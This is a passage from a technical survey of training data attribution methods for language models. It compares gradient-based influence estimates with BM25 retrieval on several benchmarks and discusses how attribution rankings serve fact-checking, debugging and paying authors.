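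BM25 had an easy task, because each function name is a unique word and the rule documents share their property words with the queries. Its score shows that the evidence was plainly in the text and that the gradient methods missed it, but not that BM25 could find a paraphrase.

A document about f12 probably also has some influence on the answer for f7, since it teaches the model that these functions return constants. But only the documents about f7 connect it with v7, and without them the model would never have trained on the token f7. As a group, those fifty documents must have caused the answer, even if removing any one of them would not have changed it.

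### Why learned tokens vanish from the score

The first of the two changes concerns the loss. With $p$ as the probability of the correct token $y$ and $z_j$ as the logit of token $j$, the usual loss (the cross-entropy) and the alternative (the negative log-odds) are

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-z_y+\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}$$

They differ only in that the second sum leaves out the correct token. The cross-entropy derivatives with respect to the logits are the prediction error, $p-1$ for the correct token and $p_i$ for any other. For the log-odds, they are $-1$ and $p_i/(1-p)$. Multiplying the log-odds derivatives by $1-p$ gives the cross-entropy derivatives in every position. Both losses depend on the parameters only through the logits, so the same holds for the full gradients:

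$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{odds}}$$

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and two wrong tokens 0.006 and 0.004. The cross-entropy error is (−0.01, 0.006, 0.004) and the log-odds error is (−1, 0.6, 0.4). They point in the same direction, but the second is 100 times as long.

The choice between cross-entropy and log-odds changes how much each token in a document contributes. Suppose the token that states the fact has a log-odds score of 1 and a probability of 0.99, while a vaguely related token has a log-odds score of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2. With cross-entropy, the token that states the fact scores 0.01 and the vaguely related token scores 0.04, four times as much. With log-odds, the token that states the fact contributes twenty times as much as the vaguely related one.

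A probability of 0.99 is realistic for these models. In the experiments with distractors, they gave tokens in the supporting documents an average probability above 0.99, and tokens in the distractors 0.80 to 0.83. TRAK's confidence factor, one minus this average, is 0.007 to 0.009 for a supporting document and 0.17 to 0.20 for a distractor. The factor therefore favors distractors by about twenty to one or more, and a distractor ranked first for every query. Dropping the factor restored TRAK's recall to 0.85 with one document per fact, but recall was still zero with fifty.

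The log-odds version is not a better approximation to the influence function. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so the correct formula uses the cross-entropy gradient, including the factor $1-p$. The log-odds likely work better because the formula uses gradients from the end of training, when another reading of the document would change very little. If researchers removed the document and retrained, the probability would no longer be 0.99. The log-odds gradient keeps the direction in which the document changes the model, but leaves out the factor that shrinks the gradient once the model has learned the fact.

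TracIn adds up scores from earlier checkpoints, so it should be less affected by this problem. But its average recall on the functions was only 0.21 with cross-entropy, compared with 1.00 with the log-odds. The training loss fell quickly, and the first of the eight checkpoints came an eighth of the way through training, when the model may already have learned much of the text.

### Scoring only the strongest tokens

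The second change addresses dilution. Yu and colleagues scored each token separately and gave the document the average of its ten highest token scores. For the gradient dot product on one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, recall changed as follows:

| Loss | Average of all tokens | Average of the ten highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

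Together, the two changes raised average recall across all tasks and corpus sizes, with gains ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product. With both changes, the dot product and EK-FAC reached a recall of at least 0.99 on the functions, with or without distractors. The new loss mattered least for EK-FAC. On the functions with distractors, keeping only the ten highest tokens raised its recall from 0.06 to 0.87 even with cross-entropy.

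Switching from cross-entropy to log-odds also changed which tokens scored highest. In a document about a sorting rule, the highest scores moved from the names of the items to the names of the queues, which are the answers. One such document rose from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

Much of the trouble with distractors came from their length. The supporting documents had about 240 tokens each and the distractors only 12. Averaging over all tokens divides a document's total by its length, so a distractor with the same total as a supporting document gets a score twenty times as high. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, the dot product's recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99.

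TrackStar's recall with distractors reached only 0.13 after both changes. Yu and colleagues suspect that its unit normalisation favours short documents, but they did not check this. They also ran TrackStar without its optimiser correction and without the matrix that discounts the question template. That matrix could have helped against distractors that copy the template.

The rules remained difficult. EK-FAC's recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55, and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35. The model has to combine the rule with a new item's properties to find the right queue, so the evidence is probably spread over more of the document. Keeping more than ten tokens per document helped on this task.

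### Whether the distractors really have no influence

The benchmark counts every distractor as an error, even though a distractor that shares the query's template and answer can actually influence the prediction. One example is "The output of g7(31) is v7" when the query is about f7.

The models' mistakes give some reason to think that the distractors did influence their answers. In the models that Yu and colleagues inspected, every wrong answer was the name of a function where a value belonged, never a wrong value. These models hadn't learned what form the answer should take, which is what the distractors teach.

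Comparing the two versions of the corpus suggests the opposite, since training without distractors is equivalent to removing them all. With five or more documents per function, models trained without distractors answered every question correctly, while those trained with them were between 78% and 99% accurate. The distractors as a group were therefore unnecessary and may have done harm. But the models trained with distractors also trained for twice as many steps and lost more general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% before fine-tuning to 31.5% without distractors and 19.7% with them.

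Removing all the distractors is also the wrong test for a single query, because it removes two opposing effects at once. The lines about g7 make v7 more likely after "The output of", while the lines about the other 49 functions make other values more likely. Testing whether the lines about g7 influenced the answer for f7 would require removing only those lines and retraining, which the researchers did not do.

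A ranking that puts every distractor above every document about f7 is hard to defend, because the model could not have learned the answer from distractors alone. A ranking that mixes the two might be accurate. The rise in recall shows that the repaired methods are better at finding supporting documents, but not whether they are better at estimating influence.

### Retraining on real facts

For that, Yu and colleagues returned to FTRACE-TREX, the benchmark of Wikipedia sentences from 2022. They picked 50 facts that mT5-small had learned in fine-tuning, removed the 11,522 examples that each method ranked highest for them, and fine-tuned the model again with eight random seeds. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with models retrained on the full data:

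| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

The comparable figures were 15 points for BM25 and 9 for all the labelled supporting examples. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new loss. Choosing the strongest tokens added little, perhaps because these examples are single sentences with less irrelevant text to dilute the score.

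These figures come from retraining, so they show that the log-odds improved the estimates of influence. The log-odds also brought the rankings closer to the labels. The share of each fact's supporting examples that TRAK selected rose from 13% with the original score to 24% with the log-odds, and the share for EK-FAC rose from 17% to 28%. Some of the mismatch between influence and support on this benchmark was therefore error in the method.

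Most of the gap remained, however. Even the best ranking missed nearly three quarters of the supporting examples, yet removing the examples it selected did about five times as much damage as removing all the supporting ones. Part of that damage came from answer patterns that many facts share. On other facts with the same relations, the drop after TRAK's removals grew from 4 points to 12 with the log-odds.

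TRAK's original score did much worse here than in 2023, when Park and colleagues reported a fall of 34%. About half of the difference comes from the starting point. The 2023 fall is measured from 100%, while the 8-point fall here is measured from the 86% that a model retrained on all the data reaches. Measured from 100%, it would be 22 points. Park and colleagues also averaged TRAK over ten models instead of using one, removed 17,914 examples instead of 11,522, and tested different facts. Yu and colleagues left the format markers around each answer out of the loss. No experiment has separated the effects of these choices.

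### Why a similar loss had not helped TrackStar

Chang and colleagues had tried log-odds gradients two years earlier and found no benefit. On the Wikipedia sentences, a version of TrackStar had an MRR of 0.293 with log-odds gradients and 0.295 with ordinary loss gradients, and the tail-patch scores were the same. But they multiplied each token's log-odds gradient by $p-1$ to convert an effect on the log-odds into an effect on the loss. The product is the ordinary loss gradient, as the equation above shows, so their comparison could not have shown a benefit.

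Leaving out the factor might not help in a pretraining corpus. The fine-tuned models in CATT were trained on each document 4 to 200 times, so they confidently predicted even the tokens that state the facts. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on each web page only twice. Many of the tokens it predicts confidently will be ordinary ones, such as "of" after "as a result". The log-odds would give these as much weight as the name of a birthplace. TRAK improved in a search of millions of sentences when Chang and colleagues reduced the weight of such tokens.

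Keeping only the highest token scores might solve this problem, but it takes a lot of computation. Computing EK-FAC and dot-product scores for every token in 5,000 short documents took 39 hours on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, scoring the 365 million passages of C4 would take a single processor more than 300 years.

### A benchmark where BM25 trails

In *DATE-LM*, the benchmark from 2025 that alters facts in the training data, BM25 did worse than the best gradient methods. Its altered dataset has 5,473 examples and 20 swaps. The queries are new prompts to which the fine-tuned model gave the swapped answer in all five attempts. The researchers also tested the same methods on a small version of FTRACE-TREX. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

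| Method | Altered facts: MRR | Recall@50 | FTRACE-TREX: MRR | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.826 | 0.313 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.970 | 0.626 | 0.465 | 0.257 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.303 | 0.226 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The researchers attribute the reversal to the entity swap, which breaks the lexical overlap between the queries and their sources and so removes BM25's unfair advantage. But what counts as a correct result also appears to have changed. In one example, the altered training text states that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. In an example query, the model generates the claim that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian confectioner, died in Canada. The sentence about the cheese may well have caused this claim, but it doesn't state or imply where Ferrero died.

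If such sentences count as correct, the altered dataset mostly tests whether a method can find examples that taught the model to replace one answer with another. Gradient methods are well suited to this because a shared answer raises their scores. Their success is evidence that they can detect influence, but not that they would find supporting documents on fairer benchmarks.

The retraining results on FTRACE-TREX show the difference between the two tasks clearly. LESS, a gradient method with unit normalisation and an optimiser correction, had an MRR of only 0.010 for the 8B model. Yet after the researchers removed the ten examples LESS ranked highest and retrained, the model answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% when they removed BM25's top ten instead. They did not report a control without removals, so the comparison shows only that LESS's choices mattered more than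 BM25's.

*DATE-LM* also tests a different kind of distractor, in a task that involves finding a few unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request lowered EK-FAC's score on Llama 3.2 1B from 0.609 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.782 to 0.766. The gradient methods confused texts with similar requests and opposite responses. As with the invented functions, the test counts the distractors as wrong answers without measuring their influence.

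### Estimates checked against single removals

Comparing a method's scores with the effects of actually removing examples measures error more directly and requires no labels for support. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* for methods that follow training step by step. They left one example out of one training step, repeated the remaining steps exactly as before, and measured the change in the loss on a test example.

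The assumed training algorithm is a large source of error. The usual formulas for estimating influence assume that each step moves the parameters directly against the gradient. Most language models train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps. On GPT-2, correcting the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and measured influence from 0.37 to 0.73. On Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

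The remaining error comes mainly from treating each step as a small, linear change. In tests on small image classifiers, the error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the removal, so examples from early in training had the least reliable scores. This is a problem for tracing facts the model learned early, though Deng and colleagues did not test facts. Their results show that an estimate can be far from the measured influence even in tests that don't involve whether a document supports a fact.

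### Asking about a concept instead of a sentence

Some irrelevant results may come from the query and not from the estimate. The loss on a sentence depends on every word in it, so a training document can score well by making the phrasing more likely. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the query with the strength of a concept inside the model:

$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\qquad f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$$

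Here $a(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents the text $x$ in one layer, and $v$ is a direction in that layer that corresponds to a concept such as malice. The rest of the formula is the ordinary influence function, but it now estimates how a training document changes the strength of the concept, whatever words the model uses to express it.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. They removed the examples each method scored highest, retrained, and had another model rate how malicious the answers were. Removing the examples chosen by concept reduced the rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The advantage was less clear on a real collection of conversations, where the best method was a much simpler one that only compares each text's representation with the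 concept.

The choice of query can change which training documents rank as influential. In one example, a model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. With ordinary influence functions, the most influential themes in the training data included legal terms and tax relief. With the concept as the query, they included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The legal texts could have had a real influence on the answer, since they make some of its words more likely. The first ranking would then be correct, but it would not measure the kind of influence the query was meant to find.

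Kowal and colleagues did not test factual recall, where the benefit would probably be smaller. The loss on a factual query usually covers only the answer, such as "Warsaw", so it contains little stray wording. Choosing the concept would also be difficult. A direction that represents Warsaw would still favour the report of snow at the airport, and finding documents about Curie's birthplace would require a direction that represents the connection between Curie and Warsaw.

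## How to read an attribution ranking

Someone who calls a top-ranked document the source of a model's answer could mean any of four things. Each needs its own check, and a document can pass one and fail the others.

| Claim | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The document states the fact | Read it, or run an entailment test | Whether it had any effect on the model |
| The method scores it as influential | Look up the score, and repeat the calculation with other settings | Whether the estimate is right |
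| One training step on it makes the answer more probable | Take a tail-patch step and measure the probability | Whether it had this effect in the original training |
| The model would answer differently without it | Remove it, usually as part of a group, and retrain | Which members of the group mattered |

A ranking shows only that the method scored the document highly. The easiest further check is to read the document and see whether it states the fact. An entailment classifier can do this for long lists, but about one in eight of the passages that Chang and colleagues' classifier accepted did not state the fact. A tail-patch step needs a comparison with a step on an unrelated document of similar length. Retraining needs several repeats and a control in which random documents are removed.

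A document's high score may be a poor prediction of what removing it would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Part of the reason is that these are different changes, and Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. Suppose that giving a document the weight $w$ in training raises the logarithm of the answer's probability by $1-e^{-3w}$. At the normal weight of 1, the slope is $3e^{-3}$, or about 0.15, which is accurate for small changes in weight. A method that extends this slope down to zero predicts that removing the document would lower the log probability by 0.15, but the actual drop would be 0.95.

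### Disneyland and Gerlaw City

Chang and colleagues printed the top passage for each of ten random queries, including "Disneyland is named after:", with the answer "Walt Disney". For this query, TrackStar ranked first a piece of local history that mentions neither Disneyland nor Walt Disney. The passage begins with two statements that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, then gives his birth year as 1817 and his arrival in Warren County as the early 1850s.

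The passage doesn't support the answer, so it would be useless as a citation. The ranking shows that, after TrackStar's corrections, this passage's gradient pointed in the direction most similar to the query's. It doesn't show that the model answers "Walt Disney", because Chang and colleagues used the dataset's correct answer for this query, whatever the model predicted. The first step is to give the model the prompt and see what it answers.

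The model can't have learned Walt Disney's name from this passage, but the passage might still help because it describes a place whose name contains a person's surname. A model that had learned this pattern could infer from "Disneyland" that the person was called Disney, and Walt is the most famous Disney. The score could also come from the shared words "is named after", which the passage repeats. TrackStar discounts wording that many queries share, but the discount may have been too weak.

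The contrast score, which subtracts the influence on a wrong answer, could help distinguish these explanations. "Roy Disney", the name of Walt's brother, fits the surname pattern as well as "Walt Disney" does, while "Mickey Mouse" does not. If the model learns the surname pattern from the passage, the passage should influence the two Disneys about equally and "Mickey Mouse" less. If the model learns only that a name follows "is named after", the passage should influence all three about equally.

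These would still be estimates, so the next check would be a tail-patch step, which means training the model for one step on the original passage and, separately, on an edited copy in which Gerlaw City is named after Robert Miller. If the original raises the probability of "Walt Disney" more, the matching surname matters. If both raise it equally, the wording alone is probably enough to raise it. If neither raises it more than an unrelated passage does, TrackStar probably overestimated the original passage's influence, at least on the finished model.

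Even a clear rise would not show that the model's answer depended on Gerlaw City. C4 presumably contains many other passages about places named after people, so removing this one would probably have no measurable effect. A practical experiment would remove all such passages, except those about Disneyland, from a smaller model's training data. A second run would remove the passages that mention both Disneyland and Walt Disney. Each run would need a control that removes the same amount of random text. If the first removal also made the model's answers about other places worse, that would be good evidence that the pattern matters, but not that the Gerlaw passage does.

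### Whether another method would agree

A second attribution method may not reproduce the first one's ranking. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal representations, separate embedding models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each, producing 35 models, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents per model. Rankings from methods in the same family correlated moderately at best, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

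Schoenegger and Roth also took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family of methods. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word-overlap and embedding methods. For some methods, such as plain gradient methods and one with a Hessian correction, the pairs were easy to predict even though the full rankings hardly correlated. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low correlation does not necessarily rule out substituting one method for another.

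That conclusion needs some care. For a single query, if two rankings without ties agree on a share $p$ of all pairs, then Kendall's rank correlation between them is

$$\tau = 2p-1$$

If two rankings agree on 75% of pairs, their correlation is 0.5, which is far from negligible. The prediction test and the average correlation can give different results because the test fits a separate rule for each query. For some queries, the rule may be that a high score from one method goes with a low score from the other. A reversed ranking then counts as predictable, while correlations with opposite signs cancel in the average. Someone who replaces one method with the other would need to know which queries have reversed rankings.

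The study measured agreement between methods, not their accuracy. Two gradient methods may agree because they share a fault, such as giving little weight to tokens the model has already learned. Rescoring with log-odds, which keeps those tokens' weight, would test for that fault. BM25 can disagree with a gradient method without either being wrong, because BM25 doesn't estimate influence.

When a method that needs little compute is used to select candidates for one that needs a lot, Schoenegger and Roth advise taking both from the same family. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that suits their claim. Choosing the method before seeing any rankings would prevent this.

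### Showing a user a source

A user who wants to know whether an answer is true needs a document that states it. The document doesn't have to have influenced the model, or even have been in its training data. Worledge and colleagues point out that one or two good sources are usually enough, so it doesn't matter if the search misses others. BM25 followed by an entailment test suits this job better than a gradient method.

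*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that matches the wording of a model's response to text in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in this data, and keeps those least likely to occur by chance given how common their tokens are. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and uses BM25 to rank them by relevance to the whole conversation. The search takes only about 4.5 seconds for an average response, because the index holds every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

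In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlights the words, and the user can open a matching web page to see the context and judge the source. The tool uses no gradients and does not estimate influence. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the response, backs it up or can serve as its citation. They recommend the tool for checking facts, but the user still has to read the page, because a page that calls a claim a myth can contain the claim word for word.

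Exact matching also misses sources with the same content in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables, where every new name interrupts the match. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was 30 to 45 points lower than that of HST, another tracing method. OLMoTrace did better only on excerpts of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

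### Debugging a wrong answer

A developer who wants to correct a false answer needs a document that states the falsehood and whose removal would change the answer. The query should contain the model's wrong answer. The developer can then search the top of the list, and the rest of the corpus, for text that states the error. Training on such text can teach a model false answers. *DATE-LM* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of true and altered facts, and the model then gave many more of the altered answers but no more correct ones than before.

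If the search finds false statements, the developer can remove them all, retrain, and check the answer and the model's other abilities. If it finds none, the model may have guessed from a name or a common answer. Adding text that states the correct fact would then probably help more than deleting the top-ranked document.

Some users need both kinds of evidence for separate reasons. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a lawyer uses a model to draft a rental contract. To check that the contract follows local law, the lawyer needs supporting sources, which may be newer than the model. The lawyer could also learn from influential training documents that the model has borrowed clauses from contracts written for another state.

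### Crediting and paying authors

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2025) proposes using influence functions to value the work of people whose writing trains language models without credit. Paying these people requires accurate scores as well as a correct ranking, because the size of each score determines how much each author receives. The method must also find nearly every important contributor and give the same result when repeated.

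In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed each music creator's whole catalogue in turn and compared the measured effect with the scores of attribution methods. One experiment used recordings from 22 catalogues, and another used melodies and harmonies from 100. Two methods could rank the creators similarly but give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude.

They judge a score by its informativeness:

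$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a,a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the creator's measured score and $a^*$ is the true contribution. Informativeness is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the score rises by one unit. If the score is the true contribution plus random noise, informativeness lies between 0, for pure noise, and 1, for a perfect measure. With EK-FAC, informativeness was negative for 6 of the 22 creators, which means that for those 6 a higher score went with a smaller true contribution.

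In Zhang and colleagues' model, the best royalty rate is informativeness divided by the creator's risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1. A creator with an informativeness of 0.1 and a risk aversion of 2 would get a 5% rate and would probably receive most of the payment as a fixed fee. Attribution was so noisy for nearly all creators in the audio experiment that Zhang and colleagues recommend fixed fees for them. Even with perfect scores, royalties are the better choice in the model only if someone values payments that follow contributions. A platform that cares only about its expected profit would always choose a fixed fee.

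Legal claims need evidence beyond attribution scores. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that scores alone do not prove copying or establish a right to compensation. An author whose work has almost no measured influence may still have a right to refuse its use.

### Choosing training data, and what attribution is for

Developers choosing data for the next model want to know what will help it, which can differ from what helped earlier models. Matlin and colleagues argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run that produced it. They want researchers to look for a property that the influential documents share and test whether it identifies useful data in a new corpus. The Gerlaw passage might suggest "explains where a place name comes from" as such a property. An explanation that makes sense to a reader could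 still be wrong, so researchers should test whether it predicts results on new data. Even if adding data with that property improves the model, the data might have helped for another reason.

An attribution ranking can contain useful information even when deleting the top documents is a poor way to use it. In a 2025 experiment, Coalson and colleagues studied a small model that produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers filtered out those words and tokens and penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between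 a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

Matlin and colleagues also say their proposal fails if selection rules derived from attribution do no better on new data than filters that take less compute. Both must have the same total computing budget, including the compute used for attribution.

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) define attribution broadly, as acknowledging that a model used a work in some way to produce an output. Creators, users and AI companies want different things from attribution, so Wührl and colleagues think no single method can serve them all and the groups should negotiate the requirements for each use. For example, a blanket licence might satisfy a writer who wants income, with no need to trace individual outputs, but a writer who wants a reputation needs users to see their name.

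How to judge an attribution ranking depends on whether it is meant to identify influential training data or to acknowledge sources. A ranking that lists none of the people who reported a fact could do the first very well and still fail at the second. Matlin and colleagues deliberately leave supporting sources out of their proposal, while Wührl and colleagues treat a reference from a claim to its source as a typical case of attribution. They disagree about which purpose matters, and better estimates of influence won't settle that.

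### Errors to avoid

- **Concluding that the model did not learn a fact from text because no supporting document ranks highly.** For at least 33% of the facts that Chang and colleagues traced in C4, BM25's top ten included a supporting passage and TrackStar's did not. Gradient methods also missed many of the documents behind the invented facts of Yu and colleagues, which the model could have learned nowhere else. The same problem affects requests to delete personal data, where an empty list is weak evidence that the data no longer has any influence.
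- **Treating a similar corpus as the training data.** *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched an open corpus because the models' own training data was secret. Its results show what kind of text might have shaped the models, but the models may never have seen those particular documents.
- **Reading first place as a large effect.** Some document has to rank first, even if none matters much. A score with unit normalisation also leaves out the length of the gradient, so a cosine of 0.2 does not mean that the document accounts for a fifth of the answer.
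- **Applying one tool's interpretation to another.** *DataDignity* (2026) describes a high rank in its own system as evidence that a document supports a response, and not as proof that it caused the response. A high rank from TrackStar is evidence of influence instead.
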